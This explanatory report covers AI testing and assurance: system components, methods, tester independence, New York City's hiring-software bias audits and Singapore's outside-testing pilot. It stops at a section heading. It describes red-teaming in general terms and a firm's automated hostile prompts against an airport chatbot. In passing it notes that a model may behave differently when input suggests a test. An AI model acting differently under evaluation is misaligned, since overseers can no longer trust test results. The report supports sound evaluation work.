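# What to Test in an AI System, and Who Should Test It

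## The parts of an AI system, the ways to test them and the kinds of tester

AI assurance means giving other people grounds to trust a claim about an AI system, for example that a chatbot gives correct medical advice or that a hiring program treats men and women alike. Those grounds are evidence and somebody's judgement of how well it supports the claim. Testing means running all or part of a system and recording what happens. Evaluation means judging the results against some idea of what is good enough. An audit checks a system or an organisation against set criteria and ends in a finding.

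Researchers do not always use the terms in these senses. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from accounting. It defines an audit as a check for breaches of the rules that focuses on a system's outcomes, mostly after release. Assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for nearly all of this.

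### A hospital chatbot, part by part

A hospital might give its staff a chatbot that answers questions from the hospital's own drug protocols, ward procedures and discharge rules. A nurse might ask it how many days before an endoscopy a particular patient should stop taking a blood thinner.

The nurse types the question into the interface, the screen and text box. An input filter, a small checking program, blocks attempts to misuse the chatbot. A search step called retrieval then picks out the few passages in the hospital's documents most likely to be relevant. The software combines these passages with the question and the system prompt, the standing instructions written by the chatbot's builders ("answer only from the passages supplied"), and sends them all to the model, the trained program that generates the text. An outside company made the model from training data, an enormous body of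 text that the hospital has probably never seen. The model may also call a tool, another program that it can operate. Here the tool looks up the patient's latest kidney test, because kidney function affects the answer. An output filter checks the draft, perhaps for doses above a set limit. The nurse reads the answer and acts on it, or rings the pharmacist instead. Afterwards, somebody at the hospital should read the logs and incident reports, and this monitoring is as much a part of the system as the software.

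Suppose the nurse gets a wrong answer. The document store may have held two versions of the protocol, and the search picked the old one. Or the search may have found the right passage, but the model misstated it or the output filter cut the sentence about kidney disease. To tell these faults apart, a tester needs to see more than the final answer, such as the retrieved passages, the tool's reply and the draft before filtering. Places inside the system where a tester can read and check an intermediate result are called interim touchpoints. Interaction touchpoints are places where the system meets a person or another system, such as the nurse at the screen, the pharmacist who uploads a new protocol, or the patient-record database. People use "touchpoint" alone for either kind, and one place can be both. For example, the kidney look-up yields an intermediate result that a tester can read, and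 it is also a contact with a database that may be out of date.

Output testing checks the whole system by its final answers or actions. Component testing checks one part alone, or compares the system with and without that part. When a system uses tools, testers have more reason to look at how it reached its result. OpenAI notes in a post on outside evaluation that testers used to ask a model a question and judge the reply, whereas current models use tools and work over many steps. Testers of these models want the trajectory, the full record of the steps on one task.

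British civil servants have written a similar division into guidance for public bodies. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework from the UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, uses "evaluation" for checks on the model and "testing" for checks on the whole system, including its infrastructure, data flows, links to other software and user interface. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (CDDO, 2025), a post from the Central Digital and Data Office, gives the practical reason that an AI system can work well in a lab and fail in real conditions. In the hospital, scoring the model on medical exam questions would be evaluation, while checking that a protocol uploaded on Monday turns up in Monday's answers would be testing.

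The framework has nine modules, from which a department picks according to risk. The functionality module tests whether the AI component works in isolation. The system integration module tests the whole path from a user's input to the final outcome, and other modules cover acceptance by real users and monitoring after launch. Before launch, Boban also wants teams to be able to measure how often staff override the system and how long it takes to shut it down. However, he also writes that testing generates evidence and evaluation interprets it, which is a different distinction between the two terms. Under this second definition, running a set of exam questions on the bare model counts as testing. It is therefore safer to check whether a report covers a model or a whole system than to rely on whether it says "testing" or "evaluation".

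*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that bodies licensed by a government to check AI systems should record exactly what they tested. Each finding would carry an "evaluation boundary" that lists the version, the components and connected systems, the permitted and excluded uses, the users and who has the final say, the data and tools, the controls, and whatever the evaluators left out. A finding on the hospital chatbot would then need a fresh look whenever the model's maker released a new version, and it would not automatically apply to another hospital with other documents and staff. This rule is demanding because model makers update often, but without it a certificate could remain in force after the system it covers has changed.

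### Methods and the claims they can support

| Method | What a tester might do with the chatbot | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (fixed tasks with a scoring rule) | Put 500 set questions to it and score the answers | This version gets a certain share right, more or less than the last one |
| Red teaming (actively searching for failures) | Try to extract another patient's record or a lethal dose | These failures can happen |
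| Simulation | Run invented cases on a copy of the record system | It behaves in a certain way over many steps, under the conditions in the copy |
| User study | Give some nurses the chatbot and others the usual handbook, then compare their decisions | Staff decide better, or worse, with it |
| Document review | Read design records, incident logs and contracts | The organisation followed, or did not follow, the process it describes |

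Benchmarks are appealing largely because they are cheap to repeat. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out their limits. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which ten governments and authorities pool their work on measuring AI. A tester must first define what the benchmark is supposed to measure and justify the belief that it does so (construct validity). Whether the result holds outside the test is a separate question (external validity). The chatbot's model could do very well on exam questions and still rely on an outdated protocol, because exam questions do not test retrieval. A model may also have met the test questions in training, or behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Automatic scoring, often by an LLM judge (a language model that marks another system's answers), encourages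 testers to measure whatever a machine can score. The network therefore wants testers to check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

Red teaming covers at least two different exercises. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, separates searching for unforeseen harms from testing a particular safeguard. Searching for unforeseen harms needs a wide mix of people who are free to test the system however they like in realistic situations, while testing a safeguard may go better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol. Either exercise can prove that a failure exists. Finding no failures shows much less, and how much it shows depends on who searched, for how long and for what.

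Neither method deals directly with the nurse who misreads a correct answer. A user study does, if it has a fair comparison, such as nurses making the same decision with only the handbook. Document review can establish that nobody was reading the incident reports, but good paperwork does not prove that the chatbot works. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not establish a causal link between a well-run project and a good system.

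### Who tests, and how free they are

First-party testing is done by the provider, here the firm that built the chatbot. Second-party testing is done by a customer or other interested user, such as the hospital before it buys. Third-party testing is done by a body independent of both. Definitions of these terms vary. Bogen defines a second party as any reviewer that has a contract with the organisation under review, which includes a consultancy hired by the builder. Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Their definition includes the same consultancy and, read literally, another department of the builder's firm.

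The best-known official case for outside testing in the United States is *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce. NTIA judges self-assessment "unlikely to be sufficient" because firms may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be, and because they often keep the results private. It acknowledges that insiders have the relevant material and more mature methods than outsiders, that their findings can lead directly to repairs, and that forcing firms to publish internal reviews might make those reviews less thorough. It wants an audit to check whether the system is fit for its intended, likely or actual use, whether its data are adequate, and whether someone with real authority and no direct part in building or running the system reviews it internally. Because there are no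 settled standards, NTIA also calls it critical that auditors disclose their scope and method.

This case rests on public comments and on experience in other fields, especially finance, rather than on measurements of how much more outsiders find in AI systems. The comparison with other fields is still persuasive, since Brundage (2026) observes that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

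An outside tester can be independent of a system's builder in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask about each one separately: who chooses the tester, who pays and whether payment depends on the result, who sets the scope, who controls publication, and whether the tester helped build the system or sells other services to the builder. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the companies developing the most advanced models largely decide selection, payment, scope and publication themselves.

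Bogen compares two audits of hiring software that show how an audit's terms affect its credibility. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which did not state how far the company had influenced the wording of the findings. The hiring firm pymetrics worked with academic researchers. It paid through a research grant to their university before they delivered any results, and the contract barred it from editing or withholding the findings, except to protect proprietary information. The researchers published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget. Both companies funded the audits of their own claims about bias, but readers have far more reason to believe the pymetrics audit. Other scholars still criticised that audit for an apparent conflict of interest.

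Control over equipment is a less obvious limit on an evaluator's independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access used to run it. In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who had authority over the design but not over these resources never reached more than partial independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine the assessment.

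Bogen places all such exercises on two axes, breadth of inquiry and degree of independence. Breadth runs from open exploration of any possible harm, through a set list of harms and then a single harm, to one defined metric. An exercise can move along either axis without moving much along the other. For example, a month in which the hospital's own staff try whatever occurs to them is broad but not very independent, while a journalist who checks one advertised accuracy figure is running a narrow, highly independent test.

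Narrow tests lead to action more easily. Gender Shades measured error rates in face analysis by sex and skin tone, and its researchers credit its single clear metric with pushing three large providers to reduce the gaps. But a narrow test misses harms that its designer did not think of. The most independent outside testers usually see only the released product and its outputs. They can therefore miss a system's reliance on stereotypes, because a system can pass a statistical test for bias and still rely on stereotypes that its outputs do not reveal. How much access a tester needs is disputed.

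### Who answers for what

Besides a tester, each part of the system needs someone responsible for it. In the hospital, the outdated protocol could easily end up with no one responsible for it, because the builder may think the documents are the hospital's job, while the hospital may assume the software will find the right one.

Kim and colleagues address this problem with a responsibility matrix. Its rows are six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects. Its columns are the stages of a system's life, from deciding that AI is worth using, through data, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. Each cell should record how far that role was responsible at that stage. The published matrix is blank because duties differ from system to system, and the assessor works them out by interviewing the people concerned. The assessor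 then rates both the process and the outcomes at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and gives the whole system one of four grades. The first grade, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", is useful because an assessor without it may feel bound to pass or fail a system they weren't allowed to examine.

The researchers tried the process on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The interviews revealed faults that no benchmark would have caught. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for", because the team had not properly consulted the intended users at the start. In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but could not find out. The grid was also hard to apply, because several people held more than one role and staff who knew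 about the early stages had left. Experts whom the researchers consulted suggested adding a role, the "integrator", for firms that build on someone else's model, and the hospital chatbot would need a row for it.

Any assessment of an AI system can be described by what the testers examined, how they did it, who they were and what access they had. In the two pilots, the researchers examined how two organisations had built their tools, one of which had already been withdrawn from service. They interviewed eleven people, none of them from the affected communities. The two assessors belonged to the team that designed the process. Their funding came from the US standards agency NIST and from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that itself sells assurance. They had access to staff but did not collect the data, performance figures or project documents, so the half of the process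 that rates outcomes remains largely untried.

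## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from screening applicants, or staff seeking promotion, with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may then ask for a different selection process, though the law does not require the employer to offer one. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency, wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

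### Which tools count and what the auditor calculates

The law covers a hiring tool if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar technique to produce a simple output about an applicant, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and the employer gives that output enough weight in the decision. Under the City of New York's final rules of 2023, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If a firm gives equal weight to a CV-scoring program, a written test and a reference, the law does not cover its use of the program. The same program would be covered at a firm that gave its score the most weight. Software that only transcribes interviews is exempt at every firm.

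For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the number who move forward divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 women and 100 men apply, and 40 women and 50 men move forward, the selection rates are 40% and 50%. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8, and the men's is 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race, such as Asian women.

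A ratio of 0.8 matters because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice works against a group, whether or not anyone intends it. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would fall below that if only 39 were selected. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

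Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's. In the city's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so women have an impact ratio of 0.82. White applicants in the same example have a ratio of 0.58, and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and still comply with the law.

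Ratios for small groups are unstable. In another of the city's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more of the 17 moved forward, the ratio would be 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must then give the reason, the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

The employer must post the summary in the jobs section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The summary must include the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each group. It must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

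The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement that has had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not have an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that uses the tool, or a significant financial interest in either. The definition does not restrict who picks the auditor, and an auditor can meet it while relying entirely on data from the vendor, as in one of the city's examples.

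### What the calculation leaves out

The audit rules don't require anyone to check whether a high score predicts good work. A program that chose applicants by coin toss would be useless for hiring, but its ratio would be close to 1 for every large group. The auditor also doesn't have to track what recruiters do later. If a tool advances men and women equally and the managers then hire only men, the audit can still show no disparity.

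The audits are required to check for bias only by sex, race and ethnicity. The requirement leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, although discrimination on these grounds is a long-standing concern in employment. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap partly to industry lobbying, based on an analysis in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues) of public comments on the draft rules.

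The median also poorly reflects how employers use scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues object that the law's metrics do not represent how employers use the tools in practice.

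Applicants who don't state their sex or race are left out of the calculation, which can greatly change the result. Suppose 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men move forward, giving a ratio of 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold. Another 50 applicants left the question blank, and 10 of them moved forward. If all 50 were women, the true ratio is 0.73. That assumption is extreme, but the published figures can't rule it out. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data in the audits they collected, they found that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule.

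These gaps are in what the law requires, and an auditor is free to do more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, notes that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer that only needs to satisfy the law has little reason to commission the extra work.

### How pooled data can hide one employer's results

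The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning the records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. These records may come from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other firms' data if it has never used the tool or has given the auditor its own records. The table shows what can happen when a small employer and a large one share an audit.

| Employer | Men who move forward | Women who move forward | Women's impact ratio |
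|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| B | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| A and B pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

Employer A may publish 0.94 even with three years of its own records, which would be enough for a separate audit. The City of New York gives almost exactly this case as an example of what the rules allow.

If there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, which can come from any other source. The summary must explain why this was necessary and how the auditor obtained the data. Test data may be the only option for a new tool, but the result depends on how closely the people in the data resemble those who will apply.

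*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pooling conceals real differences. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. The pooled records look unremarkable. The pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group in the analysis had a ratio below 0.8.

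The researchers then analysed each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. About 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% of positions and 15% of applications. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana gives the example of a model that might favour a group for warehouse jobs and reject it for finance jobs, so that the average would look balanced.

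The records cover one vendor with an unusual method and end in December 2022, before the city's law took effect. About 60% of applicants had not given their race. According to the paper, this probably led to an undercount, because positions with too few known cases had to be dropped. Adverse impact also doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify the practice. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss. Academic researchers had earlier inspected seven pymetrics models and found that the firm had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Their contract protected their freedom to publish, but inspecting seven models could not show what was happening across 1,746 positions.

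### The case for a simple calculation

The impact ratio has several advantages. It normally describes what happened to real applicants, which a benchmark cannot do. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law's purpose as making employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. The calculation needs no access to the model's code. It is also simple enough to automate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes doing so at the auditing firm Eticas, although it too criticises the law's metrics and data requirements. Anyone with the counts can check the arithmetic, whereas a broad review of a hiring process would depend far more on the auditor's judgement.

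The audits are hard to compare, which is the weakest part of this case. A 0.9 may be based on an employer's own applicants over a year, a vendor's whole customer base, or a test sample. Auditors are also allowed to leave out certain periods if they disclose the choice. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding them and extracting the figures from reports, slides and web pages. Some employers and auditors had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

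Critics of the law's scope want two different things. Some, including Gerchick and Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argue that audits should be holistic and ongoing and should reflect how employers use the systems. Such audits would cover more of what matters to an applicant, but they would cost much more and be harder to compare. Others, including Bommasani and colleagues, recommend calculating the existing ratio separately for each position, which is how US guidelines already measure adverse impact. This second proposal seems very hard to argue against. It keeps the simple number, the vendor often has the records already, and it would expose employer A. Ratios for positions with few applicants would be noisy, but the auditor could publish the pooled figure beside them.

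Much of the harm from the wider gaps comes from people misunderstanding what an audit shows. Gerchick and colleagues found early news stories reporting that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". The ratio only compares the rates at which two groups moved forward or scored well, among recorded applicants who stated their sex and race.

### Few audits, and no count of the missing ones

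About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The researchers explain why nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% without an audit report were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool. It may use one but have decided that the score doesn't carry enough weight for the law to apply. It may have commissioned an audit that isn't finished, or posted one where the students failed to find it. Or it may be ignoring the law. These cases look the same from outside, so the public can't count the employers that don't comply, a result the researchers call "null compliance".

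Employers have a financial incentive not to publish poor audit results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year's fines could in theory reach $547,500. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio could help to start one. The published results are therefore a poor guide to the tools in use. In the audits that the students found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, which may mean that the tools treat people fairly or that employers with worse numbers didn't publish them.

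The later count by Gerchick and colleagues was more thorough but not much more encouraging. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits, published in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The law would not cover all such software, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies violated it either.

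Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, in part because it leaves key terms unclear. Auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed, and worried that the loose wording would let bad actors pick favourable data or comply in form only. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which ran the study with Data & Society, dates the research to late 2023, so these are early impressions from a small group, useful for understanding how audits go wrong but not for estimating how often they do.

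### Enforcement

Some of this was avoidable under the existing rules. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarises it in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer.

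DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. This comparison is the clearest evidence of an enforcement failure because both reviews covered the same companies under the same rules. However, no court has confirmed the potential violations. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published something, so the reviews provide no evidence about employers that had published nothing.

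Finding the others means questioning employers who have not come forward. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff found that the agency had this power and rarely used it. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, draw on the technology office's expertise and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. The first two refusals are especially damaging because a shortage of complaints is weak evidence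 of compliance. Applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division that year under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities, and the firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

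The consequences of a low ratio depend largely on other laws, which are also changing. A 2025 federal executive order cast doubt on the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule, and Bommasani and colleagues consider its effect on future policy unclear. Dunham reports that in a case against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, a federal judge has ruled that the supplier can count as an employer under federal discrimination law. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies, although vendors usually build the tools and hold the data.

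A better-staffed DCWP could ask an employer to show how much weight it gives a score, which would leave fewer cases in which nobody knows whether the law applies. It could also reject an audit by someone with a stake in the vendor. But under the 2023 rules it could not object to employer A's 0.94 or demand a ratio for disabled applicants. Doing either would require new rules or a new law.

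## Singapore's pilot of outside testing for working applications

In 2025 Singapore ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which let each organisation decide what to test, kept the results confidential and published the methods. New York City, by contrast, prescribes one calculation for every hiring tool and makes employers publish the result. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised the pilot. They brought together 17 organisations with applications built on large language models and 16 firms that specialise in testing such software. About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including France, Canada and Taiwan. The testing took place in March and April, and the findings came out in May.

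The applications included a bank's email writer, a scam-checking service, a coding assistant and an airport chatbot. Nine were in full use, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. Five served customers or the public, and the other 12 served staff.

The pilot had five rules. An application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images, audio or video). It had to be live or on its way to going live, which ruled out proofs of concept. The tests had to be technical, so a review of the organisation's processes did not count. They had to cover the application and not just the underlying model. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

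The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons for testing the whole application. The first is context, because a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk, even if both use the same model. The second is complexity, because every database, filter or other program connected to the model is another place where something can go wrong.

### Who chose the risks and the testers

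Each deployer listed the risks that mattered most to it, and the pair then tested some of them. Inaccuracy was the most common, in 15 of the 17 cases. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use came up in nine cases each, unfair bias in five, and security in three. Some risks that deployers rated as high priority were not tested in the time available.

There is a good argument for leaving this choice to the deployer. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried that its answers would offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities there. Standard Chartered worried that its email writer would break the rules on investment advice. A common benchmark would probably have missed both risks. But a deployer can also leave out a risk it would rather not know about, and its priorities may differ from those of a patient or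 a job applicant.

Some deployers and testers joined the pilot in pairs, and the AI Verify Foundation matched the others. At least some of the testing seems to have been free. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the foundation's guide to the pilot's successor, warns deployers that a firm that tested for free in the pilot may now want paid work. A tester that charges nothing doesn't depend on a fee, but it may hope to win the deployer as a customer.

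The rule on outside testers therefore guaranteed only that the tester and the deployer were separate organisations. It did not give the tester control over the scope or a right to publish the findings. Five of the "deployers" were also software vendors that intended to sell their applications to other businesses, so their testers worked with the provider rather than the organisation that would eventually use the product. This matters little for learning how to test, which was the pilot's main purpose, but it would matter a great deal to a buyer who wanted proof that a particular application was safe.

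### Three checks on a hospital's summaries

The case from Changi General Hospital, a major public hospital, best shows why a tester might look inside an application. After a colonoscopy, a doctor must decide when the patient should come back for another. That decision depends on what the doctor found in the bowel, such as the number and size of any polyps, and on what the laboratory found in the tissue. A group of US medical societies publishes guidelines that recommend an interval based on these findings.

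The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the hospital's application sends the colonoscopy and laboratory reports to a fine-tuned version of the language model Claude, which writes a paragraph with eight key facts and a recommendation. The hospital hoped to use the application at scale without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic score it could trust. It had been using an off-the-shelf measure of summary quality. Such a measure may give equal weight to every claim in the source. A summary with seven of the eight facts right could then score 87.5%, even if the wrong fact was the number of polyps and the whole recommendation depended on it.

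SoftServe, a software consultancy, worked out a more detailed method with the hospital. The hospital first changed its prompt so that the model listed the eight facts in a format that a program could read. It also supplied about 100 old reports with the patients' identities removed, and its staff and medical experts prepared an answer key with the correct facts and recommendation for each. SoftServe then wrote scripts for three main checks:

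1. Does the application's recommendation match the expert's?
2. Do the facts it extracted match the expert's facts?
3. Does its recommendation follow from its own extracted facts, right or wrong, according to the guideline's decision tree?

The first is an ordinary output test. For the third, SoftServe coded the guideline as a set of fixed rules, so no language model had to judge the answer. The third check also doesn't need an expert's answer, which means that a hospital could in principle run it on every new patient. Another script looked for facts that contradicted each other, such as a size for the largest adenoma when the number of adenomas was zero. (An adenoma is a benign growth that can become cancerous.)

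Suppose a report describes one adenoma 12 mm across. Under a simplified guideline, a patient with an adenoma of 10 mm or more should return in three years and anyone else in ten. The application recommends ten years. The first check fails, so the hospital knows the recommendation is wrong but not why.

If the application recorded the size as 2 mm, the second check fails too, but the third passes because ten years is the right interval for a 2 mm growth. In this case, the model misread the report, and the hospital might fix this by adding examples of medical abbreviations to the prompt. If the application recorded 12 mm correctly, the second check passes and the third fails. In that case, the model read the report correctly but misapplied the guideline, and the hospital could use the coded rules for that step instead. The table lists three other patterns.

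| Application's size and interval | 1. Recommendation matches expert's | 2. Facts match expert's | 3. Recommendation follows from its facts | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm, ten years | No | No | Yes | Reading the report |
| 12 mm, ten years | No | Yes | No | Applying the guideline |
| 21 mm, three years | Yes | No | Yes | Reading the report, harmless this time |
| 2 mm, three years | Yes | No | No | Both steps, with errors that cancel out |
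| 12 mm, three years, but the answer key has ten | No | Yes | Yes | The answer key or the coded guideline |

Cases like the third or fourth row occurred in the pilot. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the recommendation sometimes matched the expert's even though the extracted facts were wrong. Several criteria can lead to the same interval, so a mistake about one of them may make no difference. An output test would count these cases as successes, but the same mistake could give another patient the wrong interval.

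The last row shows that the checks can also be wrong. SoftServe planned to test whether the answer key was consistent but did not do so during the pilot. Its scripts also lacked rules for a few unusual cases, so a failure on the third check could have come from the tester's own code. Someone with medical knowledge still had to review the disagreements.

The model produced the list of facts and the recommendation in a single response, so the listed facts may not be the ones it relied on. The same checks would locate a fault more reliably in a system that extracts the facts first and passes only those facts to a second step.

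The exercise took about 30 hours of the two teams' time, which is little for what it revealed about how to test the application. However, 100 reports are too few to justify removing the human check. Even if the application had made no mistakes on 100 representative reports, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The hospital and SoftServe also thought the reports varied too much for 100 to cover.

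The AI Verify Foundation drew on this case to recommend that testers "look under the hood", which means testing at intermediate points in the application as well as at the final output. It acknowledges that this takes more effort and so best suits high-stakes uses, but calls it a necessity for agents, which take many steps before they produce a result. The approach also helps people who are trying to break a system. The testing firm Advai attacked CheckMate, a multi-step fact-checking service, and improved its attacks once it knew what each step passed to the next.

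### An airport chatbot tested from the outside

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. Much like the imaginary hospital chatbot in the first section, it has an input filter, a search step, a language model and a final check on the reply. Two firms tested it, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* describes their methods.

PRISM Eval, from Paris, did the red teaming. Its software wrote hostile prompts and kept refining them based on the chatbot's replies. It sent about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and violence. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval examined only the replies, not the chatbot's internal steps. It also didn't check factual accuracy, which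 needs a different kind of test.

Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated more ordinary customers. It generated about 100 conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base and looked for invented facts, offensive language and needless refusals. To find invented facts, an automatic judge split each answer into claims and checked them against the airport's documents. This is a sensible method, but an answer copied from an outdated document would pass. The conversation topics came from the same documents, so the simulation was unlikely to reveal that a whole subject was missing.

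The two exercises covered more ground than either would have alone. But they overlapped only on hateful or offensive language, so a good result from one firm would be little reason to trust the other's result.

Neither method was designed to locate a fault the way the hospital's checks could. If AskMax refuses a dangerous request, the input filter may have blocked it, the model may have declined, or the final check may have removed a harmful draft. The difference doesn't matter to the traveller, but if the model had been writing harmful drafts and the final check had been catching them, the airport would want to know before changing that check.

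Interpreting the results was difficult too. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it needed to get an unwanted reply, but there is no accepted standard for how many is enough. It also compared AskMax with bare language models, but acknowledged that the comparison was limited because AskMax is a larger system with its own documents. The airport ended up judging the results by its own expectations. Guardrails AI adjusted its judges over three or four rounds until their decisions matched criteria it had discussed with the airport. This made the test more relevant, but it also let the airport help define what counted as a failure in a test of its own system.

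### A job-matching tool with one component left out

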